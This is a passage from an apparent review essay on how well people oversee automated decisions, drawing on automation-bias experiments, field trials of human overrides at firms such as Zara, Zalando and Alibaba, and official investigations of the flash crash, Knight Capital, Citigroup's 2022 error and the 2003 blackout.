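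Training had a limited effect. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs, again with six unannounced events and six wrong instructions. Telling them that they must check every instruction made no significant difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. But students who were taught about the two kinds of error and warned that people tend to make them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training.

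However, the warning did not reduce errors of omission. This is perhaps because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, while catching an event that the monitor has not flagged requires them to keep watching everything else.

A second person did not help either. Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. The partner had multiplication problems to do as well as helping to watch the screen, but a colleague who countersigns loans usually has other work too, so the result gives banks a reason to doubt that a second signature reduces errors.

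The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect from making pilots accountable for their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this link only when they looked through the results afterwards, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. The results suggest that adding a reviewer's name to a form will not be enough to make reviewers check more carefully.

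Asking people to make their own judgement before they see the software's answer looks more promising, since Green and Chen's participants were most accurate this way for both loans and pretrial release. It is also expensive, because a bank would have to pay an adviser to assess the whole application first, the work it bought the software to avoid. To limit the expense, the bank could use the method only for a sample of applications or for large loans.

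### Real stakes, long shifts and rare errors

Laboratory participants have little at stake. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned an average of €4.40, and nobody lost a home because of their choices. If their decisions affected real families, they might take more care, or they might refuse more often for fear of blame.

The sessions are also short. Skitka's first group of students worked for just over an hour with a break in the middle, and the professionals made only 12 choices each. A reviewer who spends one minute on each loan file reviews 420 in a seven-hour day, and does the same the next day. The experiments therefore probably understate the effects of boredom and fatigue. But they also give people no time to learn a system's weaknesses, as a good adviser may over several years.

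Automation fails much more often in most laboratory experiments than in a well-run workplace, because researchers need enough failures to count. The automated monitor in Skitka's experiment failed once every five or six minutes. Someone whose software fails once a month may be less alert than the students in that experiment were. Bowden and colleagues came closer to real conditions by having the automation fail only once, but this gave them just one observation per person.

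No participant had a boss who wanted the queue cleared or who discouraged overrides, as some managers did at Amazon and in Polish job centres. The professionals who put their company's interests first in the interviews would presumably respond to such pressure, but experiments without an employer cannot measure how strongly. Trials inside working firms can measure this, because participants still answer to their managers after the trial.

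## Field experiments on overriding the system

Trials inside working firms are more realistic than laboratory experiments but less precise. A company seldom knows the right answer to a business decision, so researchers can't plant errors and count how many the staff catch. They can instead let overrides take effect for some randomly chosen products or lenders but not others, and compare the results.

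Those results depend largely on why someone overrides the system. An informed override rests on something the person knows that is missing from the system's data, while an uninformed one comes from habit, convenience or self-interest. A company's records may not distinguish the two, and an average over both can hide that some overrides help a great deal and others do harm.

### Packers, car parts and obscure borrowers

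In Alibaba's warehouses, software tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that this made packing slower overall. They distinguish two kinds of deviation. In an information deviation, the packer knows more than the algorithm and finds a better solution. For example, a packer might see that a coat folds smaller than its listed dimensions. In a complexity deviation, the packer cannot or does not want to follow the instructions exactly, and might take a bigger box because the items fit the prescribed one in only one awkward arrangement.

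Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages the packers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The packers presumably had less repacking to do. Packers could override either algorithm, so the experiment shows that better instructions can prevent some overrides, but it doesn't measure the value of being free to override.

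Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer used software to flag products for removal from particular stores, and its merchants could overrule the software. For each product, the experiment compared randomly chosen stores where the software's decision stood with stores where the merchants made the final decision. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

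The company would have gained more by ignoring only some of the merchants' overrides. The overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that a new part has little sales history for software to learn from, while a merchant may know that a popular car is reaching the age at which that part wears out. The sales history of an old part already contains most of what a merchant could add.

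A trial in lending found a similar limit. Suppliers often act as lenders by letting business customers pay later. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B, a platform that gives suppliers a credit score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. From the end of November 2018, about half of 428 suppliers, chosen at random, could use a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit to "incorporate your expertise and private information". The others still saw only the recommended figure.

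Over the next three months, suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommendations, and the quality of their lending improved more, as measured by subsequent payments and credit scores. The improvement came only from lending to private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media page. For other customers, the extra discretion made no detectable difference to credit risk. Suppliers were also more likely to have written notes about the customers whose credit differed most from the recommendation, which suggests that they often knew something about those customers.

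Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but received more orders. These overrides would be mistakes by the model's standard, because its developers trained it only to predict late payment. But a supplier may reasonably accept some late payment to win a customer, so the system can omit one of the company's aims as well as a fact about the borrower.

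### Habit and self-interest

The fashion chain Zara provides the clearest evidence on managers' habits, although its data do not come from a randomised trial. In a 2008 pilot, new software for setting clearance prices raised revenue by 5.8%. Zara then rolled it out gradually and left the final decision to each country's manager. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, report that in the winter 2010 sale, managers followed 61.0% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% where it had franchises. The software typically recommended leaving a price unchanged for another week, whereas managers' median price cut was about 20%.

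Before the software arrived, Zara's managers cut a price when the stock seemed likely to outlast the sale, or when the cut would merge two price groups and leave them one fewer price to set. The software maximised revenue, which sometimes means leaving clothes unsold. Managers kept to their old rule, and were about one percentage point more likely to override the software for each extra week the stock seemed likely to last. Because Zara paid them in proportion to revenue, many of these overrides probably cost them money, so habit explains their behaviour better than self-interest does.

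Zara tried to reduce overrides by changing what managers saw on the screen. In 2011 it added the revenue measure that the software was maximising, but this had no clear effect. In 2012 it added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the trend in Zara's own stores. Every manager got the new screen at once, so something else may have caused part of the rise. The increase was largest among franchise managers who had followed the software least, while those who had followed it most began to follow it less. Some of this convergence would have happened anyway, because extreme figures tend to move back towards the average.

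A Chinese company that lends to small businesses uses an AI model to recommend whether to approve a loan and on what terms. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and decides. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of the profit the AI's terms would have produced. On average, the officers' changes added to profit. They added more when the officers' notes recorded things the interview could reveal, such as support from the borrower's family or the explanation for a lawsuit.

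Officers added less value when they came from the borrower's home town or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also did worse at peak hours and around national holidays, probably because they were tired. This too was an observational study, although the company assigned applications to officers at random. It covers only approved loans, so it cannot show how much the company or the applicants lost when officers refused people who would have repaid.

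In July 2024 the lender began to judge its officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Home-town ties and approval targets then harmed decisions less, and information from interviews helped more, but distrust of the AI and fatigue did more harm. An employer can apparently discourage self-serving overrides by changing what it rewards, but it may also put officers under pressure and make other errors worse. Some of the Amazon managers who kept spare workers to protect their own area's output were responding to a similar incentive.

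### Discounts that never took effect

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, ran the biggest of these trials. Its software sets a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country, and category managers can then lower the price further. They lowered about 7% of daily prices. The products they marked down brought in about 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit, so they earned roughly half the average profit per euro of sales. Managers tend to discount products that are already selling badly, so the low profit doesn't show that their discounts were a mistake. Measuring the effect of the discounts requires a comparison with similar products sold at the software's price.

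Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, made that comparison twice. Three of the four researchers work for Zalando. For each discount a manager proposed, the researchers used the company's forecasts to compare the expected profit margins at the manager's price and the software's price. The first trial used only the half of the proposals that did worst in this calculation, covering about 33,000 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, Zalando blocked these discounts on a random subset of the products without the managers' knowledge.

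| Effect of blocking managers' discounts | First trial: worst-ranked half | Second trial: all discounts |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No clear change |

The rise in profit looks enormous partly because it is measured against a small total, since half of the products in the first trial would otherwise have lost money on average. The trial was also too short to show how much of the unsold clothing Zalando later had to clear at even lower prices, which is the problem the managers were trying to avoid. Shoppers lost a discount, so they may have benefited from overrides that were bad for the company.

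The second trial covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked managers' discounts regardless of their ranking. The figures in the table are for the products that managers had chosen to discount. The researchers split these at the middle of the ranking. Blocking the better half reduced profit, and blocking the worse half seemed to raise it, although the second trial's results were too uncertain to confirm the increase.

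One weakness of the managers' discounts was that each applied in every country, although demand for the same boots may differ between Italy and Finland. A manager might have a category of 39,000 products and could hardly price each one separately for every market. The second check was even coarser, because pricing managers approved or rejected the discounts in batches that could contain thousands of products and looked only at whether the overall level suited the country's targets.

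The reason some of the discounts worked is less clear. Category managers follow fashion closely and may spot a dying trend before the sales figures show it. But the ranking came from the company's own forecasts, so it could not have identified good discounts by detecting knowledge those forecasts lacked. Huelden and colleagues suggest another explanation. Zalando limits how far the software may change a price in one week, in case a forecast is badly wrong. A manager can exceed that limit, and the forecast can then confirm that a larger cut should be profitable. The manager then contributes the authority to take a risk, perhaps some confidence in the forecast, and any private information.

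People also lose money by applying their own rules inconsistently. In an earlier trial described by Huelden and colleagues, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer used past pricing decisions by a company's salespeople to build a model that imitated them. The model's recommendations raised profits.

### Reasons that contradict the recommendation

Zalando's method sorts good overrides from bad ones after a person has proposed them. A trial with loan evaluators was instead meant to help people choose better overrides. Tian Lu of Arizona State University described it in 2026 in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. Evaluators judged loan applications with the help of an accurate algorithm, in four arrangements. They saw either limited or fuller information about the applicant, with or without the reasons for the algorithm's recommendation.

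*The Power of Disagreement*, the paper on this trial, reports that people and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, which laboratory experiments rarely find when the algorithm outperforms people. Seeing the reasons did not make evaluators disagree much more often, but it made their disagreements more likely to improve the decision. According to Lu, evaluators working with the algorithm did not approve significantly more people who later defaulted, but they refused fewer applicants who would have repaid, which benefited both those applicants and the lender.

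The algorithm's reasons helped mainly by exposing contradictions. For example, it might recommend refusing an applicant but list a long record of punctual repayment among its main reasons. Even an evaluator who knows nothing about the applicant beyond the algorithm's data then has a good reason to look again. Weighing the facts differently from the algorithm was not enough to make a disagreement useful, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators can therefore help by noticing when a particular recommendation makes no sense, but general distrust of the software is not much use.

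Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report similar results from an experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators did best when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations, and their decisions also became less biased by gender. Explanations had done little for reviewers in the laboratory, perhaps because those reviewers had less information to check the explanations against. A bank that gives its staff explanations but little other information should probably not expect the same benefit.

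### The same advice with a banker behind it

An override can also affect the customer who hears about it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied this at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. They trained an AI model on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. Twenty-seven bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the AI's risk estimate, and made the final decision on whether to recommend the investment.

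The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. They were about three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. The bankers saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI, so they had no private information to add. This part of the study used only 24 loans and was not a randomised test of overrides.

The randomised part concerned 130 customers in two branches. Each received €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans, decided once without advice, and then decided again after hearing a recommendation. The researchers told some customers that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI. A third group received the banker's advice without hearing about the AI. (The bank paid out real money on one decision for some of the customers, chosen by lottery.)

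Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice if a banker had worked on it with the AI than if it came from the AI alone. The difference appeared even for the four loans where both sources gave the same advice: 79% of decisions matched the advice when a banker was involved, and 68% when it came from the AI alone. Hiding the AI's role made no significant difference. Customers apparently responded to the banker's presence rather than to the idea that a person and a machine would check each other.

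The researchers tested this explanation in an online experiment with 100 people. Everyone received the same advice and heard that it was right about 70% of the time. The results again linked the banker's influence to emotional trust, and gave no sign that people expected better advice.

In the bank, this trust benefited customers. Those whose advice involved a banker earned about 45% more from their final decisions than those who received advice only from the AI, mostly because they followed good advice on risky loans. Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust would hurt customers if the AI were unreliable.

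### Who can switch the overrides off

Profit and accuracy measure the value of an override, usually to the company, but not whether the person making it has control. For 15 days, managers at Zalando proposed discounts that the company silently discarded. Sterz and colleagues would say that the managers lacked causal power over those prices, even though they had every reason to think they had it. They would have had no more control if the discounts had been excellent and blocking them had reduced profit.

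More discretion can also weaken control by making decisions harder to trace. Before the slider, many suppliers limited how far their employees could depart from Credit2B's recommendation. Moving the slider changed the credit report itself, so an employee could set a different credit limit and still have the paperwork the supplier required. But Credit2B did not save the adjustments, so anyone reviewing the decision later would have had less evidence of how it was made.

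A firm can use the results of such trials to remove discretion. Huelden and colleagues propose using their forecast to block the discounts it ranks low. That would probably raise profit, but managers' decisions would then be subject to review by software. Overrides based on facts missing from the forecast would be at particular risk of being blocked. For example, if a manager discounts a style after hearing that it has suddenly gone out of fashion, a forecast based on last month's sales may rank that discount among the worst. Zalando could reduce this risk by letting a random sample of low-ranked discounts take effect and checking the results.

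Alibaba used its knowledge of overrides to give packers less reason to choose a larger box, though they still could. WashU Olin's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) reports that the researchers want to support workers while "always empowering human judgment, oversight and discretion". Zara's managers also still made the final decisions after the company changed their screens. Amazon's planners, by contrast, wanted to enforce limits on staffing changes.

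Short trials also miss the value of overrides in an emergency. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe pricing algorithms that offered a textbook for $23 million and thousands of products for a penny each, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Suppose, with invented figures, that managers' overrides cost a retailer £500 a week but prevent one £200,000 error every four years. Over four years, the overrides cost £104,000 and save £200,000. A two-week trial has about a 1% chance of including the error. Otherwise it will show only the cost, and could lead the retailer to abolish overrides that save it money overall.

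A firm can restore human discretion after removing it, as the Chinese lender did. Loan officers made its decisions until 2020, and from 2021 to mid-2023 its AI approved or refused every application without them. The company brought officers back after regulators capped interest rates, which made it harder to charge risky borrowers more, and competition pushed it towards customers whose data were less informative for the model. It had not kept its old staff for this purpose. Chen and colleagues note that the new officers were experienced people from other financial institutions. The lender could recover its human judgement because other lenders still employed people who knew how to assess a loan.

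## Official investigations of trading failures

Regulators start with the kind of rare, costly failure that a short trial misses and trace the events that led to it. In financial markets, they can often time those events to the second because exchanges and banks record orders.

Trading software often carries out a decision that a person has made. For example, a customer or trader decides to sell a large number of shares, and the software splits this "parent" order into many small "child" orders so that the sale doesn't push the price down too much. Firms and exchanges restrain the software with pre-trade limits, circuit breakers and kill switches.

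A pre-trade limit blocks an order that exceeds it before the order reaches the exchange. FIA (2015), a trade association for the futures industry, described two kinds in a letter to China's securities regulator. A maximum order size stops a single order large enough to cause disruption. A maximum intraday position caps what a trader accumulates over the day, so it can also catch thousands of small orders that add up to one large mistake. Both the trading firm and the clearing firm that guarantees its trades can set either limit.

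Circuit breakers are usually run by the exchange and pause trading for everyone when a price moves too far. A kill switch lets a person cancel a firm's outstanding orders or disconnect its software. Limits and circuit breakers work without anyone watching, but a kill switch only helps once someone realises it is needed.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program that took no account of price or time and followed one rule:

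contracts to sell = 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute

These details come from joint findings that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) released in September 2010. The findings are available through the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

Tying sales to recent trading volume normally keeps a large seller from swamping the market. But volume is a poor measure of how many people want to own something. High-frequency traders use programs that buy and resell quickly, which adds to the volume without absorbing much of what others sell. If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume has a target of 1,800 for the next. If rapid reselling triples the volume, the target rises to 5,400, although the number of buyers who intend to hold the contracts may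 have fallen.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used the exchange's records of more than 15,000 accounts to examine who bought. The 16 high-frequency accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Shortly before the low point, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. Yet their trading followed price movements in the same way as on the previous three days. Their programs were apparently working normally, so an alarm designed to detect malfunctions would not have gone off.

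By 2:45:28 the mutual fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers' waiting orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, because "stop" orders, which investors place in advance to sell if the price falls to a certain level, were about to trigger one another and push the price outside a preset range of six index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning. The price steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the fall.

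The mutual fund's staff could presumably have cancelled their program at any time during those thirteen minutes. They could see the price falling, but they had chosen a program that did not take price into account. Traders at other firms could see prices and waiting orders but not who was selling, because the exchange keeps identities confidential. Nobody could have worked out the cause in five seconds, so the pause probably helped by letting new orders arrive rather than by giving people time to think.

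The pause did not cover individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The New York Stock Exchange had a mechanism for slowing trading in a falling share, but brokers' systems sent the orders elsewhere. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, reported that shares in the consultancy Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, while E-mini prices were already rising. The recorded times support CME's point that a pause in one market can send orders to another, although CME had an obvious interest in showing that its pause had worked better than a rival's.

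Researchers still dispute the cause. Nanex, a data company, argued that the mutual fund's program never placed orders for immediate execution, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were for immediate execution. In 2015 American prosecutors accused a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, of manipulating E-mini prices by placing large sell orders and quickly cancelling them. The exchange's software paused trading without anyone first having to establish the cause, which is the main attraction of a circuit breaker.

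### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the failure of Knight's order router, the program that splits orders and sends the parts to exchanges. Knight accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings.

In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Two years later it moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code that reused the old signal for switching on Power Peg, but missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody did.

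Between 8:01 on the morning of 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived or know that they were a warning. That period of about an hour and a half was the longest warning anyone had in any of these failures.

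When trading began, the eighth server started Power Peg. Without its counter, the function kept sending child orders for customer orders it had already filled. Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the customer orders as complete, but the router never received this information.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight noticed large positions building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and heavy trading made its figures late and inaccurate. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought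 and shares it had sold without owning them. At the average pace, positions grew by $2 million in less than a second, too fast for even a perfectly attentive employee to enforce the limit by hand.

An employee could still have prevented most of the loss by disconnecting the router. According to the SEC, Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to do that and had none. They searched for the fault while the router kept trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated Power Peg on those servers too, although undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a software failure.

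Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute the router ran. Its staff had causal power, in Sterz and colleagues' terms, but lacked the knowledge to use it well. Knight could have done better with ordinary safeguards. It already had software that shut down certain strategies of one trading group when losses passed a limit. It had also lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when a desk mistakenly traded on test data, but it fixed only that problem and did not check which other systems could send mistaken orders.

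### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading failure began with a person, who had several chances to stop it. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, each published an account of it.

On a bank holiday morning, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the entry created a basket of orders for 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

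The trader checked the value before continuing. But the software had lost its price data and used a price of −1 instead, so the field the trader looked at showed −58,000,000, which seemed right. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were "hard blocks", which cancel an order whatever the trader does. Most were "soft blocks", which the trader could override all at once with one button. The trader pressed it without scrolling down. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and showed only that the software could not find the figure because market data was missing. A last box then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

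The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) weakens the case for blaming this on one careless person. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader explained that the warning box came up frequently because of problems with data and price limits. That same year, auditors found that managers did not monitor overrides of soft blocks. People who see a warning box all the time, mostly for trivial reasons, will probably learn to dismiss it.

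The controls that did not depend on the trader stopped much of the basket:

| What happened to the orders | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended them after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed open until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Trading started at 08:56:40. Within six seconds the system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The desk that normally watched for them was on leave and had handed over at 08:48 to colleagues who usually monitored clients' orders. These colleagues saw the market drop, phoned other desks and searched the news for an explanation, but did not at first connect the drop with Citigroup. A second monitoring team had software that filtered out all but eight of the alerts. The team sent an email at 09:31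 and followed up four hours later.

By then the trader had already dealt with the problem. At 09:07 the trader looked at a different screen, expecting a positive position of just over $1 billion, and found a negative one of $800 million that was growing fast. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. The trader had found their own mistake in about ten minutes, while two teams whose job was to find such mistakes did not.

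Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader meant to sell but only about 0.3% of the basket, and lost $48 million. The blocks and suspensions limited the sales, as did the trading program, which was spreading them over the day. Knight's router had no such pacing and filled the firm's accounts with unwanted shares as fast as it could trade.

A hard limit on the basket's total value would have cancelled the entire order at once. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, but the bank had not extended it to London. Eleven days after the error, it added a $4 billion limit there. That would stop a $444 billion mistake, but a trader who meant to sell $58 million could still enter $3 billion without triggering it.

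### Rules that require limits in advance

American and European rules now require firms to have most of these controls. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, covers brokers with direct access to an exchange. A broker must set credit and capital limits in advance and have controls designed to block orders that would exceed those limits or that look like mistakes or duplicates. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

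Knight broke this rule and paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under it, according to the SEC (2013). Five months before the failure, its chief executive had signed a certificate that referred only to "processes" for complying. The chief executive did not notice this wording, and the reviews behind the certificate had never covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The rule had made someone at the top of the firm responsible, but tracing also requires that person to understand the system.

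The EU's rules for algorithmic trading apply where a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. They require firms to have limits and thresholds that prevent mistaken orders, and a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Britain kept equivalent rules after it left the EU. Citigroup was fined a total of £61.6 million under these and broader rules. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, recommends that exchanges have trading halts and similar mechanisms for volatile markets.

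These mechanisms let people set limits in advance, as an engineer does with a relay. Nobody can judge each of 4 million trades, but a manager can decide beforehand how much the firm is willing to lose, and software can enforce that limit within a fraction of a second. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that control can survive automation rests partly on mechanisms like these. The five-second pause in 2010 is probably the best single piece of evidence that they work, because the price had been collapsing until the second the pause began. One episode cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the timing strongly suggests it.

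### Stopping a system without steering it

The usual reply is that a limit can only block orders. It can stop a program from selling $444 billion of shares, but it can't make the program sell the $58 million that the trader intended. Citigroup's hard blocks illustrate this. They removed individual orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares and let the others through, so the trading system still received a huge basket of European shares to sell, with many of the biggest orders missing.

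A kill switch has a similar gap. It cancels orders that have not yet traded, but Knight would still have owned whatever its router had bought before somebody pressed the switch. People then have to decide how to sell those shares under pressure and at poor prices. A broker that disconnects its router also stops serving the customers whose orders go through it. That may make staff hesitate, although the SEC did not describe any such hesitation in its account of Knight.

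Mechanisms that stop trading do not direct it, but stopping is valuable when it gives a person or another system time to do something better. The E-mini market reopened with an auction in which buyers could respond. At Knight, an early stop would have let staff look for the fault without losing $10 million a minute.

A stronger reason for doubt is that people have to maintain the limits, and the PRA's account of Citigroup shows that staff failed to do so for years. A control at the bank suspended trading in a stock whose price had moved 5%, but staff raised that threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing. Nobody reviewed the threshold again until after the 2022 error, in which the control suspended only eight of the 284 orders. In another part of the bank, traders changed the maximum size in an automated quoting system about 985 times in just over a year without the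 required approval, which they did not know they needed. Baum and Laux don't count settings that nobody revisits as correction, so Citigroup had less control than its list of limits suggested.

Limits can also be turned off without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup asked its technology staff to turn off some checks that duplicated others, but a bug also turned off the control against duplicate orders. That May the bank sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single stock, more than a million in all. Bainbridge's question about who notices a broken alarm applies here, because the missing control would also have alerted Citigroup's risk staff. Without it, the exchange noticed the problem before they did.

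The main programs in these failures followed instructions that people had written. A size limit would work equally well on an AI model that chose its own trades, because it applies to the order and not the reasoning behind it. Other checks would be harder to apply to such a model. The SEC suggested that Knight could have compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. That comparison is simple when a customer has asked for a specific number of shares, but there is no such number when a model decides for itself what to buy. In 2026, few British financial firms expected to let AI agents execute trades within a year, so many may still have time to devise a substitute.

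### Errors that the controls caught

Investigators chose these cases because something went badly wrong, so the cases cannot show how often the same controls work. If Citigroup's hard blocks had cancelled the entire basket, the trader would have retyped the number in the right field, and no regulator would have written about it. The three failures are as consistent with controls that miss one serious error in ten as with controls that miss one in a million.

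Hindsight also makes the remedies look more obvious than they were. The arithmetic confirms the FCA's finding that a limit on the whole basket would have prevented the 2022 error. It is harder to know how many other missing controls Citigroup could have worried about that morning, and which of them would have seemed more urgent. Knight and Citigroup both settled, so no court tested either firm's case.

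Citigroup's internal audits come closer to describing ordinary conditions. In November 2020 auditors tested 31 controls on the business where the error later occurred, and judged 61% of them effective. But that percentage doesn't measure how many mistakes the controls caught. Banks and exchanges could count those from their own logs, along with the legitimate orders that their limits rejected. A firm that doesn't count the rejected legitimate orders might tighten its limits after every failure, until traders request exceptions so often that whoever grants them stops reading the requests.

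## Official investigations of power grid and air traffic failures

Stopping operations helps less in infrastructure than in finance. An exchange can pause trading for five seconds and a broker can disconnect its router, but a grid company can't stop supplying power without causing a blackout, and aircraft can't wait in the air until engineers have found a fault. Official inquiries into failures in North America, Britain, and Spain and Portugal recorded what the staff knew, what they could do and how long they had.

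### Silent alarms in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people, and some places had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout to the area run by the Ohio electricity company FirstEnergy.

Grid operators rely on alarms because nobody can watch every line and power station at once. Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing one event, and no more alarms appeared. The rest of the control system kept collecting accurate data and sending it to neighbouring companies. But FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system, so the grid looked normal to its operators even as it was failing.

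At 14:41 the server running the company's alarm software failed, and the software moved automatically to a backup. The software was still stalled when it moved, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Each failure sent the company's IT staff an automatic page. They restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but the alarms were still frozen, and the staff didn't ask the operators whether they were working again.

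Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected, which pushed their power onto other lines. A neighbouring company, American Electric Power, had phoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 to report that one of the three had briefly disconnected and come back. When it phoned again at 15:19, FirstEnergy's operator answered that there had been no alarm, so there was no problem. The missing alarm thus misled American Electric Power as well, which dismissed the reading from its own equipment as a "fluke".

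Like Skitka's students, the operators missed events that their automated monitor did not report. They could have found the failed lines by searching through many separate screens, but they saw no reason to. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before, though, so the operators had some grounds for doubting them.

The regional coordinator, Midwest ISO, should have provided a second check. It normally ran a program every five minutes to estimate the state of the grid. An analyst switched off the automatic runs to fix a problem, forgot to switch them back on, and went to lunch. Further data problems followed, and the coordinator effectively lacked its main early-warning tools from 12:15 to 16:04.

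At 15:42 a FirstEnergy operator told the IT staff, "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers." By about 15:45 the shift supervisor thought the company was losing its system. The last chance to prevent the wider blackout passed at 16:05:57, when an overloaded line disconnected and set off a cascade. The task force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then would have prevented the wider blackout. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's demand that afternoon, and about a fortieth of the demand in the area the blackout eventually affected.

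FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to cut customers off but may not have had the means. They could operate few of the necessary switches remotely. Their emergency plan, written mainly for power shortages, involved sending people out to switch off groups of customers in turn. The operators had never practised an emergency on a simulator. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they lacked epistemic access for an hour and a half, and then had about twenty minutes in which their causal power was doubtful.

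### One flight plan and two identical programs

The British air traffic failure of 28 August 2023 began when a computer shut down as a safety measure. NATS, the company that provides air traffic control in British airspace, investigated the failure and published its findings.

Controllers need an accurate flight plan for each aircraft they handle. Plans usually reach NATS through Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, and a program converts them for an older NATS system to read. At 08:32 that morning, a bank holiday, the program received a valid plan for a transatlantic flight. The plan had an unusual combination of six features involving two waypoints with the same name. The program could not interpret the British part of the route, so it stopped to avoid giving a controller false information.

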